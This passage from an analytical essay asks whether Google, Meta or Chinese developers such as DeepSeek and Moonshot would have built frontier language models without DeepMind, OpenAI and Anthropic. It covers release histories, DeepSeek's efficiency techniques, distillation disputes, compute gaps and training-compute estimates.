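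The second view fits the record before ChatGPT better. Google refused or postponed a release several times between 2020 and 2022, even as its chatbot improved greatly. If the first popular chatbot could only have come from Google, a delay of one to three years seems more likely than a delay of a few months. But it would have come from whichever company was ready and willing first, so Google's reluctance sets only an upper limit on how long the public would have waited.

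### Release and capability

Google kept building better models even though it was cautious about releasing chatbots. It trained PaLM while refusing to release LaMDA, and its AI Principles did not rule out a larger successor. Any effect ChatGPT had on the models themselves therefore came mainly from how others reacted to it.

Google changed a great deal in response to ChatGPT. Less than five months after ChatGPT's release, Google merged two groups of AI researchers that it had kept apart since 2014. Lichtenberg reports that ChatGPT's success drove the decision. The merger might have happened eventually anyway, because Dean's argument about wasted computing power did not depend on ChatGPT and would have grown stronger as models became more expensive. Releasing products also helps to improve the models. Dean says that Google has long learned where its Search results fall short by watching what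 users do, and that the same is true of AI models. If Google had kept its chatbots to itself, it would have had only its employees and paid workers to learn from.

Some evidence also suggests that Google lagged behind OpenAI in capability, for reasons unrelated to caution. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google did not present Gemini, its first model to rival it, until that December. Google took those nine months even though it had GPT-4 as an example and had its people and chips working together. Without OpenAI, it would have lacked the example and probably some of the urgency, so a model as good as GPT-4 would probably have arrived at least nine months later than it did, unless another company had built one first. This is a stronger reason than Bard's late release to think that OpenAI sped up the development of AI itself.

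DeepMind's effect is harder to judge. If Google did not have the resources for two frontier projects, having DeepMind as a separate laboratory may have slowed Google's language models before 2023, because each group trained models with computing power that the other could have used. Without DeepMind, Google might have put its effort into a single large model sooner. But Google Brain's credit system spread chips thinly even within one laboratory, and Google would have lost the research behind Chinchilla and many of the people who went on to build Gemini, unless it had hired them itself.

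## Meta's AI strategy before and after ChatGPT

Unlike Google, Meta did not own a safety-motivated lab, but it had run a well-funded AI lab since 2013. If Meta was heading towards frontier language models before OpenAI built them, the case that someone else would have built them is much stronger.

### A research laboratory in a social media company

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, chose Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and neural network pioneer, to run the laboratory, FAIR. LeCun first asked whether the company would share its work openly, as Goldman (2024) reports in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*. "Nobody has a monopoly on good ideas," he told Zuckerberg. FAIR then published papers, code and models for a decade. In Patel's *Mark Zuckerberg*, an April 2024 interview, Zuckerberg says he expected work towards general intelligence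 to produce innovations that would improve everything Meta did. He did not think of FAIR as a source of products in its own right.

Before ChatGPT, Meta had no big plans for a consumer chatbot. It made its money from AI by using it to choose which posts, videos and advertisements people saw. As late as February 2023, its finance chief said that "basically all of our AI capacity" went to advertising, feeds and short videos (Reuters, 2023). Meta placed a large order for graphics processors because it wanted to recommend videos as well as TikTok did, and the processors later proved useful for language models. Zuckerberg told Patel that he doubled the order in case something else came along.

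LeCun doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. According to Ynetnews' *AI godfather warns language models are a 'dead end'*, he argues that a model trained on text cannot grasp the physical world or plan complex actions, and that even a house cat understands cause and effect better. He prefers "world models", which would learn how their surroundings behave from video and spatial data.

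LeCun's most quoted statements of this view date from 2025, but his doubts seem to have affected Meta's research earlier. *Where Is Meta's Generative Play?*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting from 2023, says that language-model researchers struggled to get computing power and engineers because LeCun was unenthusiastic. The available chips often went to individual researchers' pet projects, much as they did under Google Brain's credit system. The anonymous employees who said this were explaining a failure in hindsight, so they may have blamed LeCun too much.

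### OPT, Galactica and LLaMA

Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, two years after GPT-3. Until then, the largest dense language model it had released had 13 billion parameters, although it had also released a sparse one with 1.1 trillion. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) describes an attempt to "roughly match" GPT-3 in size and performance so that outside researchers could study such a model, since only a few rich laboratories then had full access to one. Meta's researchers copied most of GPT-3's settings to reduce the risk of unstable training.

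Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 graphics processors. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. When the model's error shot up, the team had to return to an earlier saved copy. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 tasks and did worse on three. Meta could therefore build a model of this kind, with some difficulty, but its stated reason for building one would not have existed without GPT-3.

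*Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) was a more original project, intended to help scientists cope with the number of papers being published. The team trained a model of up to 120 billion parameters on a selected collection that included more than 48 million papers, textbooks and lecture notes. The model scored 68 per cent on a test of recalling equations, against 49 for the latest version of GPT-3, and 20 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, against 9 for Google's much larger PaLM.

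In November 2022, FAIR put Galactica online for anyone to try. Goldman reports that it cited papers that did not exist and described the benefits of eating crushed glass, and that the researchers took it down after three days of intense criticism. OpenAI released ChatGPT twelve days later. ChatGPT also made things up, but people judged Galactica on its accuracy because Meta had presented it as a new way to use scientific knowledge. Google had made a similar mistake when it assessed Meena as a search engine. Unlike Google, Meta was willing to let the public try a flawed chatbot, though not to keep it online through a scandal.

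LLaMA followed in February 2023. In its Chinchilla research, DeepMind had studied how to get the best model from a fixed training budget. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a company with many users also has to pay to run the model, and that a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. They trained four models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on public data. The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single graphics processor, and the largest was competitive with Chinchilla and PaLM.

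It is unclear whether ChatGPT prompted this work. The training text included Wikipedia copies from summer 2022, which suggests that preparations may have begun before ChatGPT's release, but the largest model took only about 21 days to train, so Meta could have started training it afterwards. The models' design draws more on Chinchilla than on any chatbot. Without DeepMind and OpenAI, Meta's researchers would have lacked the finding they built on and the best-known model they were trying to beat.

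### GPT-4 as the target

Four people familiar with the company told Reuters that Meta did not make generative AI products a priority until after ChatGPT. A Meta spokesman replied that several teams had been building them for more than a year but confirmed that the work had accelerated since then. In February 2023 Zuckerberg created a generative AI group and put Ahmad Al-Dahle in charge, with instructions to develop leading models and "put them in product at record speed".

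Zuckerberg told Patel that he started the group in response to both ChatGPT and the new image generators. Even without OpenAI, the image generators might have prompted Meta to start a similar group, though that group would presumably have focused less on language.

The new group's first large release was Llama 2, in July 2023. Meta did not focus on programming when it trained this model, because few people were likely to ask for code on WhatsApp. It then found that training on code made a model reason better about other subjects, so it used much more code to train Llama 3. Zuckerberg also worried that if another company advanced in reasoning, Meta's "basic chat bot" would look inferior to that company's product. He concluded that Meta had to "solve general intelligence". A company can therefore come to pursue AGI without founders who fear or revere it, though Zuckerberg did so partly because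 he was worried about competitors.

Meta's executives were more blunt in internal messages, some of which a court unsealed in January 2025 in Kadrey v. Meta, a copyright case in which authors sued the company for training its models on their books. "Our goal needs to be GPT-4," Al-Dahle wrote in October 2023 to Hugo Touvron, the first author of the LLaMA paper, according to TechCrunch's *Meta execs obsessed over beating OpenAI’s GPT-4 internally, court filings reveal* (2025). He added that Meta needed to "learn how to build frontier and win this race". Executives and researchers treated GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as the standard to reach. They were dismissive of Mistral, a French company that also released open models, and Al-Dahle called it "peanuts".

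These messages are better evidence than Meta's announcements because the people writing them did not expect the public to read them. They are strong evidence of how Meta chose its targets once the race was under way. But Al-Dahle wrote them almost a year after ChatGPT's release, as head of a group that ChatGPT had helped bring about, so they are weak evidence of what FAIR would have done without that race.

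Meta came close to its goal in July 2024 with the largest Llama 3 model, which had 405 billion parameters and matched or beat the best closed models on several tests. However, *Mark Zuckerberg publicly praises Meta's Llama AI* (Hays, 2024) reported that the internal coding tool for Meta's own programmers still used OpenAI's GPT-4 alongside Llama.

### The overhaul of 2025

Llama 4 disappointed developers when it came out in April 2025. Independent researchers soon found that Meta had chosen benchmarks that made one version look better than it was, according to *In pursuit of godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race*, a New York Times article carried by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. Meta had also fallen behind on reasoning models, partly because it had less experience with reinforcement learning.

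Zuckerberg responded in June by investing $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hiring its 28-year-old founder, Alexandr Wang. Wang took charge of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Superintelligence here means AI more powerful than the human brain. Meta approached more than 45 OpenAI researchers and offered at least one of them as much as $100 million. Quartz reported that most of the new lab's researchers had built text-based systems like GPT-4. Executives also discussed investing less in Llama and using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models instead, although a spokesperson said Meta remained committed to Llama.

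LeCun, who had reported to Meta's head of product, now reported to Wang. LeCun later said that Zuckerberg had "basically lost confidence" in the people behind Llama (VnExpress, *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*). In November he announced that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company working on world models. Fortune (2025) reported that he chose Paris for its headquarters because Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized" by generative AI. Olson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, took his departure as a sign that Zuckerberg had stopped looking for the next breakthrough and was trying to clone ChatGPT.

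Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Ars Technica called it Meta's most credible AI model yet, but a former employee quoted in its article *Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* thought the company had set "a pretty low bar" for it. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) followed in October and announced leading results in coding, in memory and in tasks that a model carries out for a person. Meta had begun rebuilding its AI work from the ground up only fourteen months earlier. It describes its aim as "personal superintelligence" for the billions of people who use its products.

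### Could Meta have led?

Meta certainly had the means. In *Meta's Bizarre AI Infrastructure Choice Costs Them $100s of Millions*, published in May 2023, Patel and Wong ranked it third in AI, behind Microsoft with OpenAI in first place and Google in second, and expected it to buy more of Nvidia's leading chip that year than anyone else. Its fast recovery in 2026 also suggests that its AI work had mainly lacked money and Zuckerberg's attention. If so, any sufficiently exciting product might have affected Meta as ChatGPT did, whoever released it.

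But Meta would have needed that product. It built OPT to match GPT-3 and Llama 3 to match GPT-4, and when Llama 4 fell short, it recruited researchers from OpenAI. Galactica, a tool for scientists, was its only large language model that clearly had a purpose of its own. Left to itself, Meta would more likely have built specialised tools like Galactica, better video recommendations and perhaps LeCun's world models than a general-purpose assistant.

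Meta released OPT 24 months after GPT-3, when language models were a low priority at the company, and its largest Llama 3 model 16 months after GPT-4, when they were a high priority. Meta had an example to follow both times, so a reasonable rough estimate is that Meta alone would have been at least one and a half to two years behind OpenAI's actual dates. It might have shortened this lag by hiring people who in reality joined OpenAI. Google, which presented PaLM a month before OPT, was also ahead of Meta and would probably still have built the first very large general model.

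Meta matters more to the question of who would have released a popular chatbot. It had no search business to protect, and its researchers were willing to release an unreliable model to the public, as they did with Galactica. However, the criticism of Galactica made Meta more cautious. Meta required researchers to apply for access to LLaMA, and LeCun explained that the last time the company had opened a model to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face".

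### What Llama gave other developers

The restrictions on LLaMA failed within weeks, when someone leaked its weights, the parameters it had learned in training. Anyone with the weights could skip pretraining, which took 2,048 graphics processors 21 days for the largest LLaMA, and fine-tune the model for their own purposes at far lower cost. So many developers wanted to do this that Meta's leaders debated every week whether to release the next version openly. Zuckerberg decided in favour, and Meta made Llama 2 free for research and for commercial use by all but the largest companies.

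By November 2024 developers had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI told Goldman that more than 90 per cent of the open models in use were based on Llama. Chinese developers were among those who built on Llama. Touvron and colleagues had hoped that sharing LLaMA would "accelerate the development" of large language models, and it surely did for companies that could not afford to train their own. OpenAI and Anthropic already had better models and gained less, mainly from techniques that outsiders developed on Llama and published. Llama therefore probably did more to spread existing abilities than to bring AGI closer.

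Some of this sharing would have happened without OpenAI, because FAIR had published its work since 2013. But FAIR would have had less to share if it hadn't been trying to match GPT-3, and Zuckerberg's commercial reasons for openness depended on having rivals. He argued that giving Llama away didn't threaten Meta's revenue the way it would for companies that sold access to their models. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, thought Zuckerberg also wanted to stop one or two companies from controlling all access to AI. Meta has since become more selective about what it shares. An analysis quoted by Parekh in *AI*, a 2026 newsletter, describes its approach as a hedge, open enough to attract developers but closed where Meta thinks its biggest models give it an advantage.

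## Chinese developers as followers or independent innovators

Some Chinese developers built on Llama, but as a group they have had less contact with the safety-motivated labs than most developers outside those labs. They recruit mainly from Chinese universities, and their government has its own ambitions for AI. If these developers were heading for AGI anyway, removing the three Western labs would have mattered less. But DeepMind may have influenced the government's ambitions before any Chinese company built a large language model.

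### AlphaGo and the national AI plan

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie, the world's top player, 3–0 in May 2017. Beijing blocked live coverage of Ke's defeat, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S.* (2017). On 20 July the State Council, China's cabinet, released a plan to catch up with American AI research by 2020 and lead the world in AI innovation by 2030.

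The investor Kai-Fu Lee calls Ke's match China's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a burst of research spending. The South China Morning Post's *‘Made in China 2025’* credits the match with setting off the whole state-directed effort to catch up. The evidence for this is thinner than the number of articles suggests, because Quartz, Axios and CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, all relied on one New York Times report. In it, two unnamed professors who had advised the government said that the Go defeats had played a role. But the idea was not pure hindsight, since Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, connected the matches with the Chinese military's interest in AI more than a month before the plan came out.

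The dates are evidence against the strongest version of the claim. Officials are unlikely to have written such a broad plan in the two months after Ke's defeat, although Lee Sedol's defeat, sixteen months before the plan, could have prompted it. The State Council had already listed AI among the priorities of a programme called Internet Plus in July 2015, before either match, and several ministries followed with a three-year AI plan in May 2016. The United States published its own AI research strategy that October, which gave Chinese officials another reason to want one. By the time the plan appeared, according to DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), AI conferences were common in China's big cities and investors had many meetings with chatbot start-ups.

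Lee also notes that Chinese investors supplied 48 per cent of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017. But the plan came out halfway through that year, so it cannot have prompted all of that investment. AlphaGo probably made the plan more urgent and ambitious, but China would most likely have adopted one within a few years anyway. The plan covered almost every use of AI, including robots for exploring the Arctic, so it wasn't a bet on AGI. It is connected to language models mainly through two research institutes that opened in 2018 with government support, the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI).

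### Large Chinese models before ChatGPT

Both institutes helped to build China's first very large language models. The table lists four of the best known.

| Date | Model | Developers | Parameters | How the developers referred to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory and others | 200 billion | As an example of learning tasks from a few examples |
| June 2021 | Wu Dao 2.0 | BAAI | 1.75 trillion (sparse) | As a model one-tenth the size of theirs |
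| December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory | 260 billion | As proof that making language models larger works |
| August 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and partners | 130 billion | As the model to equal or beat |

Huawei and its partners passed GPT-3's size with the largest version of PanGu-α eleven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, while Meta took two years to match it. Huawei and its partners trained PanGu-α on 2,048 of Huawei's own Ascend chips, using Huawei's own software. But they trained the largest version on only about 40 billion word fragments, against 300 billion for GPT-3, so it learned much less than a model of its size could have. Wu Dao 2.0's much larger parameter count is also misleading, because the model was sparse, a design that BAAI adapted from Google's work.

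GLM-130B was a stronger model that beat GPT-3 on many English tests. The Tsinghua team trained it on 400 billion word fragments in Chinese and English, using 768 Nvidia chips for about two months, and released its weights to researchers four months before ChatGPT came out. The team used its own training method, which combined the approaches of BERT and GPT by teaching the model to fill in blanked-out passages as well as to continue a text. Even so, the team described the project as an attempt to release a model at least as good as GPT-3.

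Chinese developers therefore had the skill and hardware for such models well before ChatGPT, but they took their goal from OpenAI. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) examined 26 large Chinese models and emphasised how closely government, companies and universities worked together on them. With this support, developers could get large training runs funded without having a product in mind. That made China more likely than Meta to have tried something like GPT-3 independently, although the institutes were also quick to adopt whatever was already attracting attention abroad.

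Many more Chinese organisations began building language models after ChatGPT's release. Chinese organisations launched about 130 models between 2019 and July 2023, 64 of them in the last seven months of that period, according to figures reported by BIIA. Baidu presented its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only in August, after regulators approved it. Without ChatGPT, Chinese companies would have faced the same censorship rules with less reason to hurry, so they probably would not have released the first popular chatbot.

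### DeepSeek's origins

DeepSeek is the Chinese developer most likely to have aimed at AGI without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2015 to trade by mathematical methods instead of human judgement, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. In 2021 he began buying thousands of Nvidia chips, as Ma (2025) reports in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup*. High-Flyer announced its move into large models in April 2023 and funded DeepSeek itself, so Liang did not have to persuade outside investors.

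In an interview that May, translated in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), Liang said DeepSeek's models had no direct connection with finance. High-Flyer's original team had worked on AI before it succeeded in trading, he said, and AGI was "probably one of the hardest things we can do next". Sun's *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* (2025) reports that he later said he wanted to lead in AGI, not only in AI. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which draws on leaked minutes, describes him as convinced that machine learning inevitably leads to general intelligence and that no other problem is worth solving now. He stresses curiosity and China's need for original research rather than the dangers of AI, so DeepSeek was not a safety-motivated lab.

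GPT-3 could have been Liang's reason for buying his chips, but ChatGPT could not, because he bought them before it existed. He said in the 2023 interview that GPT-3 had made the direction clear in 2020 by showing that progress would need enormous computing power. A year later, he said, most people still did not understand his purchases. Without OpenAI, Liang would probably still have wanted to work on AGI, but he might have bought fewer chips or taken longer to choose language models.

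### What was new in DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek's best-known inventions make large models cheaper to train and run. When a transformer writes a reply, it compares each new word with all the earlier ones, so the computer has to keep the keys and values of every earlier word in memory. In a long conversation this takes up so much memory that one chip can serve only a few users. For DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, the researchers replaced the stored keys and values with a much shorter list, a method they named multi-head latent attention:

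c = W₁h, k = W₂c, v = W₃c

Here h is the list of numbers that represents a word in one layer, and the three W's are matrices that the model learns in training. The first matrix compresses h into the short list c, which the computer stores. The other two recover the keys k and values v from c. V2 makes 128 comparisons in parallel in each layer, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers, so ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per word in each layer. V2 stores 576, including 64 for the word's position. In 2019, Shazeer had saved memory at Google by making all the comparisons share one set of keys and values, but this reduced quality somewhat. DeepSeek reported that its method worked better than ordinary attention.

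DeepSeek also changed the "mixture of experts" design. Usually, each layer of such a model contains several small networks, called experts, and the model sends each word fragment to only one or two of them. DeepSeek split the experts into smaller pieces and used more of them at once. With 16 experts and two active, there are 120 possible combinations. Cutting each expert into four and using eight of the 64 pieces takes the same amount of calculation but allows about 4.4 billion combinations, so each piece can specialise more narrowly. DeepSeek also kept some experts active for every word fragment, so that the others did not all have to learn the same general knowledge. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion for each word fragment.

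For R1, the reasoning model of January 2025, DeepSeek relied on rewards that a computer can check. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program compares each result with the known solution or, for code, runs tests. The algorithm then scores each answer against the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

r is the reward, and A determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. If 4 of 16 answers are right and each right answer earns a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Right answers then score about +1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6. When right answers are rare, they score even higher, so the model learns most from an unusual success. The standard algorithm at the time needed a second large network to estimate how well each answer was going, and DeepSeek's group average made that network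 unnecessary. Checkable rewards are also harder to exploit than a second model's opinion, which RLHF depends on, but they do not work for questions without a definite answer.

Latent attention is the most original of DeepSeek's three techniques. The company's fine-grained mixture-of-experts design refined one that Google had developed, and OpenAI had already shown with o1 that reinforcement learning could improve reasoning. OpenAI and Google may have had similar unpublished methods, but DeepSeek could not have copied those.

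### The reported cost of V3

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek said it left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data, and it also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. The run used 2,048 H800s, which would have cost tens of millions of dollars to buy. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel's guess that the company had access to more than 50,000 comparable chips. If he was right, the final run used about 4 per cent of them.

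The low figure is good evidence of efficient engineering, but it leaves out even DeepSeek's own failed experiments, so it is a poor guide to what the company would have spent to build the first model of this kind.

### Distillation

Chinese developers may also have saved money through distillation, in which a developer puts thousands or millions of questions to a stronger model, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They then trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on the resulting 10,750 examples.

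Distillation is common and legal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies say the companies extracted billions of word fragments from models including Claude, GPT and Gemini, often through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. They describe this as the core of the companies' strategy and say DeepSeek used the outputs to train V3 and R1.

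Chinese officials had defended distillation at talks with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu that July. According to an American official, they called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. The same official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, an American security expert quoted by Just Security, calls the practice theft but likewise describes it as "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

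DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion word fragments, so even ten billion fragments from American models would have been less than 0.1 per cent of the total. Even so small a share could have had a large effect, because the Shanghai project suggests that a few thousand well-chosen examples can make a large difference in the last stages of training.

Timing and technique support the two insiders' view better. DeepSeek had published its fine-grained experts, latent attention and reinforcement learning algorithm by May 2024, and a model's answers do not reveal how its designers arranged its layers. DeepSeek also trained one version of R1 by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, without first training it on worked solutions from another model. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately distil OpenAI's models for V3's pretraining, though the web pages it collected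 contained many answers those models had written. Distillation therefore cannot explain DeepSeek's main inventions, but it may explain much of how quickly Chinese models acquired particular skills.

### How far behind China is

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between the release of a model's weights and the release of the first publicly available closed model with the same score on an index of many tests. By this measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, was 95 days behind, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. By 3 December that gap had grown to 93 days because a month had passed. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

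The result depends on what counts as a release. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October. Counting from that date would reduce the initial gap to 52 days. But American companies may have reached the same scores months earlier with models they didn't release, which would widen the gap.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted results on 35 tests that Moonshot itself had published. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat one of OpenAI's leading models on 19 of them but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on its index of cybersecurity tests, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. *The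 Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GLM-5.3's score as 160, compared with 162 for a model OpenAI released in April and 171 for the leaders in October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

China is much further behind in computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye estimated the site's power supply from its cooling equipment, then used that to estimate how many chips it could hold. Their estimate is equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

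National figures also show a large gap. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). China is mainly short of advanced chips, which American export controls restrict. It is far less short of buildings and electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's total data-centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States.

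Chinese developers have thus come within a few months of the leaders with about a seventh of the computing power. Efficient methods such as DeepSeek's are one explanation, but it also takes less computing power to follow than to lead. Parekh adds that Chinese companies have used smuggled Nvidia chips and rented others in data centres outside China, so the figures for chips inside the country understate the computing power they can use.

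### What Chinese developers would have done without a leader

A lag of 64 days is a poor estimate of how long Moonshot would have needed without Claude or GPT, because followers learn from leaders. The lags suggest that Chinese developers depend on the leaders. Models improved enormously between R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, yet all three of these Chinese models were about two to four and a half months behind at release. If the Chinese companies had worked independently, we would expect their lag to vary more as the American companies sped up or slowed down. Shared causes, such as better chips and published research, could also keep Chinese and American models close together, but distillation and imitation are the simpler explanation.

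In a 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said that people often put China one or two years behind the United States, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation. Unless that changed, he said, China would always be a follower. Two years later, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* described Moonshot's model as the work of a lab very good at scaling up known methods.

There is also evidence of original Chinese work, some of it older than OpenAI's language models. Researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing introduced residual connections in December 2015, the month OpenAI was founded. These let information skip a layer unchanged, which makes very deep networks much easier to train. Every transformer uses them. In 2026 Moonshot improved on them by letting each layer choose which earlier layers to draw on, and one version matched the standard design with 20 per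 cent less training compute. Baidu found scaling laws for language before OpenAI did. Everlyn and colleagues rank Seedance, from the Chinese company ByteDance, as the world's best video generator.

Given this record, Chinese researchers could probably have invented what was needed. But they had less reason to risk so much money on one very large general model before anyone had shown that it would work. Liang was an exception, but he founded DeepSeek only in 2023, after GPT-3 had influenced his plans. If the safety-motivated labs had never existed, China would therefore have done little to shorten the delay in the early 2020s, when Google was the stronger replacement. If the labs had instead closed in 2026, DeepSeek and Moonshot could have continued with their own methods and goals, though with far fewer chips than an American replacement.

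The next few years may provide better evidence. In November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved to cut off Chinese developers' access to smuggled chips, rented chips and model outputs at about the same time, according to Parekh. If the lag stays short, Chinese developers probably depended on American models less than the American government believes. If it grows, it will be hard to tell whether losing the outputs or the chips mattered more. Either way, Chinese developers will still be able to see what the leading companies have achieved, so the result will not show how they would have done without those companies.

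## Training compute and notable models by developer

Training compute gives a rough measure of how long outside developers took to match each of the three labs' largest models, because it can be estimated on one scale for every model since 2018. Test scores are a poor way to compare models from different years because the tests keep changing.

### How to estimate training compute

A dense language model uses all its parameters on every token, or fragment of text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which brings the total to six operations:

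C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, counting repeats. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

For a sparse model, N includes only the parameters used on each token. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all its parameters would make the estimate 18 times too high.

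If a developer does not publish these numbers, researchers can multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reached. This share is typically 30 to 50 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's database of models. The two methods can give different results. For the original transformer, the short formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸, but Google's figure, based on processor time, was 2.3 × 10¹⁹.

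Epoch AI labels its training compute estimates "confident" if it expects them to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" if within a factor of 10 and "speculative" if within a factor of about 31. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

### Counts of notable models

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the organisation's database covered more than 3,700 models by late November 2026. Epoch AI marks some of these models as notable. Its *Inclusion* requires a notable model to meet at least one of these conditions: over 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, the best performance on a recognised test, comparable historical importance, or a training cost above $1 million (or 1 per cent of the most expensive model's cost, if that is more). Staff can also add other models at their discretion. The citation threshold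 seems to have risen, since the questions and answers in Epoch AI's *AI models* still give it as 1,000.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses this database and counts 95 notable models for 2025. Companies built 87 of them without academic partners, and universities built one by themselves. The table groups the 20 organisations with the highest number of notable models in each period. A joint model counts for every organisation that worked on it.

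| Type | 2025 | 2014 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI start-ups outside China | OpenAI 19, Anthropic 7, xAI 5 | OpenAI 59, Anthropic 13 |
| Large companies outside China | Google 12, LG 4, Meta 3, Nvidia 2 | Google 191, Meta 86, Microsoft 42, Nvidia 29, Salesforce 12 |
| Chinese companies | Alibaba 11, DeepSeek 4, ByteDance 3, Moonshot 3, Z.ai 3, MiniMax 2, Baidu 1, Ant Group 1 | Alibaba 25, Baidu 13, ByteDance 10 |
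| Universities | Tsinghua 4, Illinois 3, two in Hong Kong and Shenzhen 1 each | Stanford 26, Tsinghua 26, Carnegie Mellon 25, Berkeley 20, five others 72 |
| Nonprofit | Allen Institute for AI 1 | Allen Institute for AI 12 |

OpenAI and Anthropic worked on 26 of the 95 notable models in 2025, or 27 per cent. Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's models as Google's, and including all of Google's models raises the share to 40 per cent. Other developers made the remaining 60 per cent.

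The leaders have changed somewhat since 2023. That year, *Who is leading in AI?*, by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, compared companies' citations, inventions and training runs and found that Google, OpenAI and Meta led on most measures, while the leading Chinese companies, such as Tencent and Baidu, had less influence. Meta has since fallen to three notable models a year, and Alibaba now releases almost as many as Google.

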